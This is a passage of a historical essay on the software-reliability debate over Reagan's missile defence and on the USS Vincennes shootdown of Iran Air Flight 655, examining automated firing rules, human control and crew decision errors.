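John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in a letter dated 31 July that the critics were "speaking beyond their competence" to help a political cause. He hoped SDI would work but took no position on whether it could (McCarthy 1985). He argued that no accepted principle of computer science allowed anyone to conclude that a mathematically possible program was impossible to write and debug. He added that no one had yet chosen the weapons and sensors that the program would control.

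Parnas replied that McCarthy had criticised essays he had not read. His claim was only that nobody could *know* the program was free of serious errors. This is a good answer, but Parnas had helped to cause the confusion by introducing the essays as an explanation of why many computer scientists believed such systems "cannot be built". He also wrote that he could not do the job himself even with unlimited resources. His evidence supports the weaker claim, that nobody could know, much better than the claim that the systems cannot be built.

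Martin Moore, a programmer whose message appeared in the same forum, objected that people already relied on systems they could not fully test. He had written most of the software for the central computer at Cape Canaveral that destroyed rockets when they veered towards populated areas, and he considered the risk of failure acceptably low. Incomplete testing was a more serious problem for SDI, because its software would face an opponent looking for cases its programmers had missed, whereas Moore's system dealt with American rockets whose designers wanted it to work.

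### The Eastport group's loose design

The panel continued without Parnas and published its conclusions that December as the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). It accepted more of his argument than the public quarrel suggested. Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day with the members in August, reported that they agreed nobody could build the software described in the government's original SDI study with existing methods. They did not expect AI, automatic programming and proofs together to solve the problem either, and wanted to change the problem instead.

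The original study had described an ideal system in which every weapon shared complete information about every target. The Eastport Study Group thought contractors had followed this design too closely, choosing the sensors and weapons first and leaving the software until last. It recommended small battle groups of satellites that could fight on their own and exchange only brief summaries with higher levels. Without central coordination, two groups would sometimes fire at the same missile, but preliminary simulations of the boost phase suggested that this would take only about 20 per cent more shots.

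In return, the software would be simpler and easier to test, and the failure of one battle group would not necessarily disable the others. The group that proposed this design compared it with the American missile force, which nobody had ever fired all at once. If a type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners assume that about 80 per cent will do so in war, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. If battle groups also failed independently, engineers could test a few and infer how the whole defence would perform.

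This was the best technical reply to Parnas, and a sensible way to design almost any large system. Its weakness is the assumption that battle groups fail independently. If 100 groups each have a 10 per cent chance of failing and their failures are unrelated, about ten will fail and almost never more than 20. But if they all run the same program, and the 10 per cent is the chance that the enemy has found a trick it cannot handle, then usually none will fail and one time in ten all 100 will. The average is ten failures in both cases, so testing single groups cannot show which case applies.

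The group's answer was to have different companies write different software. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in an experiment published in 1986. They had 27 programs written separately from the same specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance. Diversity helps, but programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and a mistake in a shared specification affects every program written from it.

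Loose coordination also suits some layers of the defence better than others. In the example of the 1,000 sites, a defence with information on every warhead's target saved more than twice as many sites as one without it. The Eastport group wanted to keep coordination based on such information while the warheads coasted through space, but admitted that engineers would find it difficult to test directly and would have to rely on simulations.

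### The debate at MIT

The two sides debated in October 1985 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Danny Cohen, who had led the Eastport group, and Charles Seitz, one of its members, argued that the software was feasible. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, whose objections to military computing were as much moral as technical, opposed them. Jacky attended for CPSR's newsletter, and the national press covered the debate.

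Cohen and Seitz reasonably objected that critics had attacked one centralised design, and that it made little sense to declare a system impossible before anyone had chosen its structure. A simpler structure could make the programming much easier.

Parnas later replied that the battle groups were less separate than they looked. Each would need tracking data from others to work well, and its own software would still be a very large program that nobody could test in realistic conditions. Dividing the work makes each piece easier to understand, but the programmers would still not know what Soviet decoys would look like.

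### A defence that need not be perfect

The defenders' other main argument was that the software did not have to work perfectly. The Eastport Study Group assumed that any program of this size would contain errors, and wanted designers to limit the harm those errors did. It expected the first deployments to help mainly by making Soviet planners less certain of success. A Soviet general who needed to destroy nearly all American missile silos might decide against attacking if he thought a third of them could survive.

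This argument is strong because the general cannot test the defence either, but accepting it means giving up the goal that Reagan had announced and that Parnas had judged the software against. By 1988, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the SDI organisation maintained that it had never aimed for a leakproof shield. Parnas and the panel disagreed largely because they were judging different systems.

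A defence that always stops half the warheads is different from one that has an even chance of stopping all or none of them, although both stop half on average. The deterrence argument usually assumes the first kind, but Parnas argued that nobody could rule out something like the second. Uncertainty may discourage a cautious attacker in either case. It should also discourage a cautious defender from giving up other protection, so having the system would not make it safe for the United States to reduce its own nuclear forces.

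An imperfect defence may make a crisis more dangerous. It would work better against the few missiles that survived an American first strike than against a full Soviet attack, which would give Soviet leaders a reason to fire early. If both countries had missile defence weapons in orbit, each might also gain by attacking the other's satellites first. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the SDI organisation had not seriously studied that situation.

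### The 1988 congressional study

Parnas and Seitz sat on the advisory panel for the Office of Technology Assessment's study, but the office alone was responsible for the findings. The office concluded that there was a significant probability, meaning one "large enough to take seriously", that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. It defined a catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 per cent of the system's performance.

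The office did not calculate this probability, and it wrote that there would never be good technical answers about the software's dependability. It based its judgement on experience with large systems such as the telephone network, which had become dependable only through years of use and correction. No American system resembled a full missile defence closely enough to serve as a model. The office was not even sure that the software would pass its peacetime tests, because fixing one error might introduce another.

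It also criticised how the SDI organisation was spending its money. Of about $276 million committed to battle management by mid-1987, roughly $78 million was for simulations and the technology behind them. Only $2.5 million was for new software engineering methods, and $3.1 million for making hardware and software fault-tolerant.

SDI officials answered that the problems were manageable, and that the armed forces had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Aegis air defence system without fully testing either. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, said the office was wrong to claim that the software would be unreliable and the communications easily jammed.

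The officials' precedents are weaker than they seem, because Minuteman missiles do not depend on one another and a ship's crew can practise against real aircraft and target drones. But the study did not show that the defence would fail, and it acknowledged that Congress might reasonably choose to trust software that had passed every available test. If the defence was meant to deter an attack and did so, nobody would find out whether the software worked.

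### Working and firing

Whether the software should be allowed to fire on its own does not depend only on whether it works. It might work reliably and still start a fight that the president would have avoided, or its errors might do so little harm that they would be acceptable.

The Office of Technology Assessment identified four points at which people might intervene. They could put the system on alert, release its weapons, switch to a backup program, or choose tactics for the last layer of defence. Nobody could approve each shot, because the system might have to fire thousands of interceptors within minutes. Once on alert, it would run almost completely automatically, so in practice the important human decision would be whether to delegate control to it in advance.

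In one of the office's hypothetical conditions for firing, if three or more missiles take off within a minute, the computers fire when they detect the fourth. This rule would ignore a single test or an accident, but a system using it might have shot down Soviet missiles that were not part of an attack. Latham had mentioned in 1984 that the Soviet Union had recently launched a large number of such missiles from operational silos and submarines within a very short time.

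Members of the Eastport panel told Horning that the worst outcome of a mistaken shot would be the loss of a rocket or satellite that posed no threat, because the weapons would not be nuclear and could not reach the ground. That would be much less terrible than a mistaken nuclear launch, which is a good reason to allow a missile defence more freedom than a retaliatory force. The panel recognised one exception, a proposed laser powered by a nuclear explosion.

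"Worst" still seems too strong, because the rocket might have a crew. In a crisis, the Soviet Union might also mistake the sudden loss of its missiles or warning satellites for the start of an American attack, as Biden had feared. Finn and DuPont quote CPSR's description of SDI as "an armed early warning system", which is apt because under SDI a false warning could lead directly to shooting.

A higher threshold would reduce this danger. If the Soviet Union launched 1,000 missiles almost at once, a defence that waited for the fiftieth would lose very little, and it would be much less likely to mistake an exercise for a war. Smaller launches would then need a human decision, and the defence might miss some missiles while it waited. The Eastport group also wanted commanders to be able to release only some of the battle groups. Elected leaders should make choices like these, because even with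 perfect software someone would have to weigh the risk of missing a warhead against the risk of starting a war by mistake.

### Machine-checked proofs and Golden Dome

The United States never built SDI's space-based defence, but some of the technical limits on it have since eased considerably. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. seL4 had about 8,700 lines of code, far more than the programs whose proofs Parnas had seen, and the proof took around 20 person-years. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in December 2025 that AI would reduce the work enough to make such proofs practical for ordinary software, because a model can write the proof and a simple checker will reject any mistake. Parnas's point about the size of proofs is therefore much weaker than it was in 1985.

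Smith's point still holds. Kleppmann expected writing the specification to become the difficult part. An AI model can learn to recognise decoys from examples, but an enemy can keep its best decoys hidden until it uses them.

President Trump revived the idea of a national missile shield in an executive order of January 2025, and the programme soon became known as Golden Dome. The order called for interceptors in orbit that could hit missiles during the boost phase. Cheaper rockets have made this more affordable, but the Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2025 that enough interceptors to stop one or two North Korean missiles would still cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years.

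Faster computers can shorten the time needed to confirm a launch, and cheaper satellites can put more interceptors within range. Both could give a person a little longer to decide whether to fire. Neither the executive order nor the cost estimate specifies who would make that decision, or how many missiles would have to be launched before the system could fire without human approval.

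## The Aegis cruiser Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

### The Stark

Reagan's missile shield never reached the stage where its software had to tell an attack from something harmless, but American warships in the Persian Gulf were already doing this daily. Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980 and both were attacking merchant ships, so the US Navy was there to protect tankers.

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the American frigate Stark, hitting it with two Exocet missiles and killing 37 sailors. The crew had detected the aircraft but did not fire at it or at the missiles. They had left their Phalanx, an automatic anti-missile gun, on standby. The Navy reprimanded the captain, who soon retired.

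The Navy then revised its rules of engagement. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) that under the new rules captains did "not have to be shot at before responding" and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships and crews.

A simple formula shows how the Stark could change a captain's reasoning. Suppose his shot always stops an attacker, and any attacker he ignores will hit his ship. He should then fire when the chance that an aircraft is hostile is higher than

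threshold = harm of a wrong shot ÷ (harm of a wrong shot + harm of a hit on the ship)

If he considers the two harms equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. If the memory of the Stark leads him to treat a hit on his ship as three times as bad, it falls to 25 per cent. He will then fire on much weaker evidence, even though the aircraft overhead are no more dangerous than before.

In *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, Rochlin (1990) distinguished overlooking a real threat, as the Stark's crew did, from accepting false information as true. Without better information or more time, a captain who guards against one of these errors makes the other more likely.

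### From detection to firing

The Vincennes was a billion-dollar cruiser built around Aegis, a combat system for protecting aircraft carriers from massed Soviet missile attacks. Its main radar can search, track and guide missiles at the same time, and according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* it can follow more than 100 targets. The radar steers its beam electronically from fixed panels, so unlike an ordinary rotating radar, it can detect a contact again almost at once without waiting for a full turn. The computer combines these detections into a track with a course, speed and altitude.

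Identifying an aircraft is harder. The ship sends a coded radio query, and a device on the aircraft replies with a number. Only military aircraft reply in Mode II, but both civilian and military aircraft use Mode III, so a Mode III reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is harmless. Operators also consider airline schedules, radio contact and the aircraft's behavior. Crowe pointed out that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The radar operators on the Vincennes could not tell a large aircraft from a small one.

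Aegis then helps the crew rank the threats and assign a weapon to each. It also eases the shortage of firing channels that limited the ship facing 20 missiles in the earlier example. Most older ships had to keep a radar pointed at the target for a defensive missile's whole flight. If the flight took 40 seconds, each radar could deal with two targets in 80 seconds. Aegis steers the missile by radio for most of the way and needs a separate radar to illuminate the target only at the end. If that takes eight seconds, each of these radars can deal with ten targets in the same 80 seconds.

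The crew's role in firing depends on which mode Aegis is in. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for ships' combat manuals, distinguishes manual, semiautomatic and automatic ways of matching weapons to threats. In a semiautomatic mode, Aegis needs human approval to fire. In the fully automatic mode, the crew enters the conditions for firing beforehand, which the Navy calls "doctrine", and can then only veto firing.

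A crew in mid-ocean might set the system to engage anything that approaches below 500 feet at more than 500 knots. No airliner flies that low and fast, so the rule would be fairly safe. But it would not cover an enemy bomber at 12,000 feet, and any rule broad enough to include the bomber might also include an airliner.

### Phalanx and Patriot

Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radars, is a ship's last defence. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the final 1.5 km in five seconds, too short a time for an operator to examine each target and approve the shot. In automatic mode the gun fires at anything whose speed and course match an incoming missile's. The crew can also set it to search and track without firing. On the day of the shootdown, one of the Vincennes's two Phalanx guns was in this mode and the other was out of order.

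Mistakes happen even at such short range. In February 1991 a Phalanx on the frigate Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released as a decoy, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri.

The Army's Patriot missiles fly much further, which puts many more harmless aircraft within their reach. Work noted that Patriot and Aegis crews could quickly take back control from the automatic mode, which was especially important with friendly aircraft nearby. But during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board task force later found that the batteries had operated largely automatically and that their crews had learned to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles while friendly aircraft flew tens of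 thousands of missions.

Later naval systems offered crews the same choice. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a Navy training text, describes a system that could recommend a shot to its operators or, in automatic mode, fire the ship's weapons itself.

### Seven minutes on 3 July 1988

Iran had built launch sites for Silkworm anti-ship missiles near the Strait of Hormuz, and Crowe considered an Aegis cruiser the best defence against them. The Vincennes left for the Gulf at short notice in April 1988, missing two of the exercises that ships usually completed before deploying. Its crew had never been in combat.

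On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the ship's helicopter. Captain Will Rogers headed towards them at high speed. He reported that the gunboats were closing on him, received permission to fire, and opened fire at 10:13 local time.

Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai with 290 people aboard, took off from Bandar Abbas. It was 27 minutes late. Iran's military also used the airfield and had recently moved F-14 fighters there. American intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the Fourth of July weekend.

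Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation. His team reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony, with distances in nautical miles:

| Local time | Recorded distance and altitude | What happened on the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, taking off | The radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The crew broadcasts its first warning on a military frequency |
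| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The crew begins warnings on the civilian frequency, an operator reports an F-14, and one of the ship's guns jams |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its task force commander that it intends to fire at 20 miles |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers decides not to fire yet |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Soon afterwards, a sailor begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
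| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Rogers has turned the firing key, and the ship launches two missiles |

The F-14 report probably came from an awkward piece of equipment. The identification operator had to select an aircraft on his screen and separately set the distance at which his panel would pick up replies. He selected Flight 655 as it left the runway but did not change the distance for almost 90 seconds, so he was still picking up replies from the airfield. Unusual atmospheric conditions carried radio signals a long way that day. Fogarty thought the panel might have picked up a military aircraft on the ground replying with the Mode II code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14s.

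The operator announced a possible F-14, and someone gave the airliner that label on one of the large screens. The main computer had recorded only the airliner's correct Mode III code. The crew had also checked a list of airline flights without finding this one. When an officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard.

Five of the ship's nine warnings went out on the military frequency, which an airliner had no reason to monitor. The ship addressed the other four to an unknown aircraft, identified by details such as its course and speed, so the pilot would have had to work out that they were for him. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to listen. Only the nearby frigate Sides broadcast a warning that included the airliner's code, about a minute before the missiles hit. Obeying a warning could also be dangerous.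 Less than a month earlier, a British Airways flight had followed an American frigate's instruction to turn and nearly collided with another airliner.

Rogers let the aircraft come ten miles closer than he had planned. In the last half-minute, the sailor who coordinated information about air contacts reported over the ship's internal circuit that the aircraft was losing altitude. Rogers's chief adviser on air defence passed this on without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. The missiles hit Flight 655 at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship, killing everyone aboard.

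### The captain turned the key

Aegis supplied information and prepared the shot, but Rogers decided to fire and turned the key himself. His task force commander had agreed on condition that he first warn the aircraft, and a crew member pressed the button authorising the launch. Some accounts are therefore wrong to describe the shootdown as the failure of an autonomous weapon.

That day, in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), the president described the shootdown as a "proper defensive action". Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that senior Navy officers had feared for weeks that the disaster would discredit Aegis, until leaked findings blamed the crew. Fogarty judged that the system had worked as designed. He wrote that Rogers "might not have engaged" the aircraft if he had relied only on the system's data.

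Fogarty recommended no punishment for anyone. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, nevertheless issued a letter of censure to Rogers's air defence adviser. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* identified the adviser as Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig. Crowe thought the letter unjustified, and the defence secretary had it withdrawn. Rochlin noted that the Navy later decorated Rogers and Lustig, with citations that did not mention the airliner.

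### Climbing or descending

Navy medical officers suggested that the sailor who reported the descent had distorted the data without realising it. Once he believed the aircraft was an attacking F-14, he may have rejected anything that didn't fit. They called this "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also considered the simpler explanation that the sailor had read out the distance, which really was falling, or confused it with the altitude.

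Some later analysts suspected another mix-up, this time over track numbers. The ship had first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, but the airliner's number then changed to 4131. Two minutes before the shot, someone on the Vincennes briefly called up 4474, which by then belonged to a different aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Several of the crew remembered the airliner flying at about 445 knots, though its recorded speed never reached 390. Fogarty found no confusion of track numbers in the data link between the ships, but that does not rule out someone asking about the wrong number.

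Poor display design made such mistakes more likely. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show altitude. The smaller consoles showed it as a number, without indicating whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember one reading and compare it with the next. According to the recorded data, the airliner was climbing at about 30 feet a second. A sailor who looked twice, five seconds apart, might have seen the number change from 11,230 to 11,380 while the ship was turning hard and books were falling off the desks.

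Computer specialists discussed these problems at length, and Steve Philipson was among those still writing about the case nearly a year later in RISKS Digest (1989), the online forum that had carried much of the argument about missile defence software. By then Crowe had recommended that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. An arrow would have shown Rogers whether the aircraft was climbing or descending without relying on anyone's memory.

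Whether it would have changed his decision is less certain. Crist thought the final report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have settled the matter, because the aircraft could still have attacked from its real altitude. Some invented numbers show why they could reasonably disagree. Suppose Rogers starts with an even chance that the aircraft is hostile, and 95 per cent of airliners at this point in their flight are climbing. The chance that the aircraft is hostile then depends on how many attackers would also be climbing:

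| Share of attackers that would be climbing | Chance it is hostile if descending | Chance it is hostile if climbing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 10% |
| 40% | 92% | 30% |

A correct altitude reading prevents the shot in both rows if the captain's threshold for firing is 50 per cent, but only in the first row if it is 25 per cent. A captain who is more afraid of another Stark will have a lower threshold, so a correct reading is less likely to stop him.

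### Stress and other people's judgements

Psychologists testified about the case to the House Armed Services Committee in October 1988. In *Peril for Pilots*, Squires (1988) described their concern about the "glass cockpit", in which crews receive so much information from computers that they make serious errors of judgement. Richard Pew warned that operators may treat a computer's recommendation as more authoritative than it is. Robert Helmreich called a related problem "automation complacency".

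These dangers are real and seem to have affected Patriot crews in 2003, but they do not fit the altitude error very well, because the crew of the Vincennes would have done better to trust the computer more. Richard Nisbett's testimony fits better. He said that people under stress may treat other people's judgements as fact, and Lustig had told investigators that he had "no reason to doubt" the men reporting the descent.

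The way Rogers had organised his crew made such errors harder to catch. He practised what the Navy calls command by negation, in which subordinates act within their responsibilities unless the captain objects. This resembles the human veto over an automatic weapon, with officers in place of the computer. For the Gulf, he had moved his best air defence officer to a seat beside him, where the officer also had to report the battle by radio. The less experienced officer who took over that officer's old position had little authority, so the more junior sailor who reported the descent effectively became the leader. The ship's internal voice circuit was so busy that the sailor had to wait for gaps to speak.

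Rochlin rejected stress as an excuse. He argued that confusion and fear are normal in battle, and that a ship that cannot operate correctly under them has failed as a weapon, even if all its equipment works. He compared the Navy's satisfaction with Aegis to claiming that "the operation was successful but the patient died". He was right that the crew and the displays are part of the system, but stress still helps explain why trained people failed to make a simple check, and designers need to know this to prevent similar failures.

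The Navy began a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, because of the Stark and Vincennes incidents. Researchers linked six consoles to imitate part of an Aegis control room and recorded everything crews did as they dealt with ambiguous contacts. In interviews, experienced officers rarely described comparing options. They usually recognised a familiar kind of situation and responded in the standard way, and when the evidence conflicted they looked for a story that would explain it.

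On this view, scenario fulfilment is an ordinary and often useful way of thinking that led the crew to the wrong answer. The researchers developed displays that showed the evidence for and against each interpretation, and trained leaders to give their teams regular summaries. Both helped in simulated battles. But officers in a laboratory know that a contact may be a trick, so they are probably more willing to change their minds than a crew under fire.

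### A system for another kind of war

Fogarty wrote that the Navy had designed its methods of telling friend from foe mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could often react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target. Aegis could not provide its usual early warning because aircraft taking off from Bandar Abbas, only 47 miles from the Vincennes, were already close.

The crew's experience in the Gulf may also have misled them. In the month before the shootdown, American ships there challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. A sailor used to these proportions would expect a challenged aircraft to be military. But airlines had scheduled ten flights from Bandar Abbas that Sunday alone, while Fogarty listed eight F-14 patrols from the airfield over the previous eight days. The airline schedule was a strong reason to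 check, though it did not prove that the aircraft was harmless, because other military aircraft also used the airfield and the gunfight made a military flight more likely.

Rogers also gave weight to the aircraft's position, because airliners usually kept close to the middle of their route. Flight 655 was about three miles from the centre of a corridor 20 miles wide. The large screen showed the corridor only as a slightly misplaced line, which made a normal position look suspicious.

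Rochlin thought the smaller and simpler Sides showed what was wrong with the Vincennes. By his account, the Sides faced exactly the same circumstances and correctly recognised the aircraft as an airliner. The evidence in the Department of Defense investigation only partly supports this. Some of the Sides's crew did identify a civilian flight, but the officer they said they told did not remember hearing it. Their captain considered the aircraft harmless partly because it would not pass close to his ship and because he doubted that an F-14 could do much damage to one. He could have been right to ignore it without knowing what it was. His circumstances also differed, since the Sides was 18 miles from the Vincennes and was not fighting gunboats.

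The Vincennes was in that fight partly because of decisions Rogers had made. David Carlson, who commanded the Sides and had followed the events by radio, wrote in 1989 that he thought the cruiser's crew had wanted a chance to show what Aegis could do, though this was a guess about their motives. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged that the Vincennes had been in Iranian territorial waters, although its crew had said in their warnings that it was in international waters.

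In 1988 Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran, whose gunboats had started the fight and whose controllers had let an airliner fly over it. The controllers should have warned the pilot if they knew about the battle. But Iran's share of the blame does not explain why the Americans misread their own data. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

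### More automation, less automation or more time

The case also affected the argument about missile defence. govinfo's *VINCENNES (U.S.S.)*, an index to the Congressional Record, lists the article "What if the Vincennes Had Been Star Wars?" among material from a Senate discussion of weapons reliability that September. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, which is longer than a boost-phase defence would have for its whole engagement. But if the computer had decided whether to fire, the crew's false reports of a descent would not necessarily have affected the result.

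What Aegis would have done in automatic mode depends on its doctrine. Suppose it was free to fire once an aircraft had ignored warnings and come within 20 miles:

| Further condition in the doctrine | Recorded data on Flight 655 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Within 20 miles at 10:22 | Fires about a minute and a half earlier than Rogers did |
| Aircraft is descending | Climbing throughout | Does not fire |
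| Aircraft replies with an Iranian military code | Civilian code throughout | Does not fire |

Rogers had told his commander that he intended to do what the first rule prescribes, but he hesitated, so in this case a machine following that rule would have fired slightly sooner than he did. Either of the other rules would have saved the passengers. But an Iranian pilot could have defeated those rules by attacking in level flight or switching off his transponder. Iranian F-4s that threatened American ships in April 1988 had sent no identification code all day.

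Using automation to check reports is more promising. Work argued that software better at combining and processing data might have prevented the shootdown by relieving an overloaded crew. Even in 1988, a program could have compared the direction of flight with the label "F-14, descending" if someone had entered that label. Today's AI could also listen to the crew and warn the captain when a spoken report contradicts the radar. Sailors might ignore the warning if it sounded too often, and the software has to keep running in combat. In its report for fiscal year 2025, DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, still raised concerns about the stability of software in the Aegis display system.

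In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for an incoming missile. Both airmen ejected safely. After thirty-six years of improvements to Aegis, a crew expecting an attack could still mistake a harmless aircraft for a threat.

Less automation might have prevented the shootdown indirectly, because the Navy would have had less reason to send the Vincennes and Rogers might have been less willing to approach the gunboats. But it would not have helped a crew already fighting the boats, who without Aegis would have had to track the aircraft with poorer information and more manual work.

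More time would have helped only if someone had used it to check. Reading the altitude on a console took a second or two, and Lustig had longer than that. If the aircraft had been an F-14 carrying ordinary bombs, it would have needed to come within two miles to attack, so Rogers might have waited most of another minute. But he had to consider that it might carry missiles with a range of up to 13 miles, in which case it was already close enough to attack.

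The crew needed fewer distractions more than they needed extra time, and Rogers could have reduced the distractions by staying out of the gunfight. Fogarty proposed other simple remedies. He wanted airliners to climb above 25,000 feet before crossing the Gulf, where American crews were unlikely to consider them a threat, and he wanted warnings to include the aircraft's identification code. He also found that American ships had too few civilian-band radios to monitor the distress frequency and talk to air traffic controllers at the same time. In the last minute of Flight 655, the pilot made a routine report to the controllers at Bandar Abbas that he was climbing through 12,000 feet.
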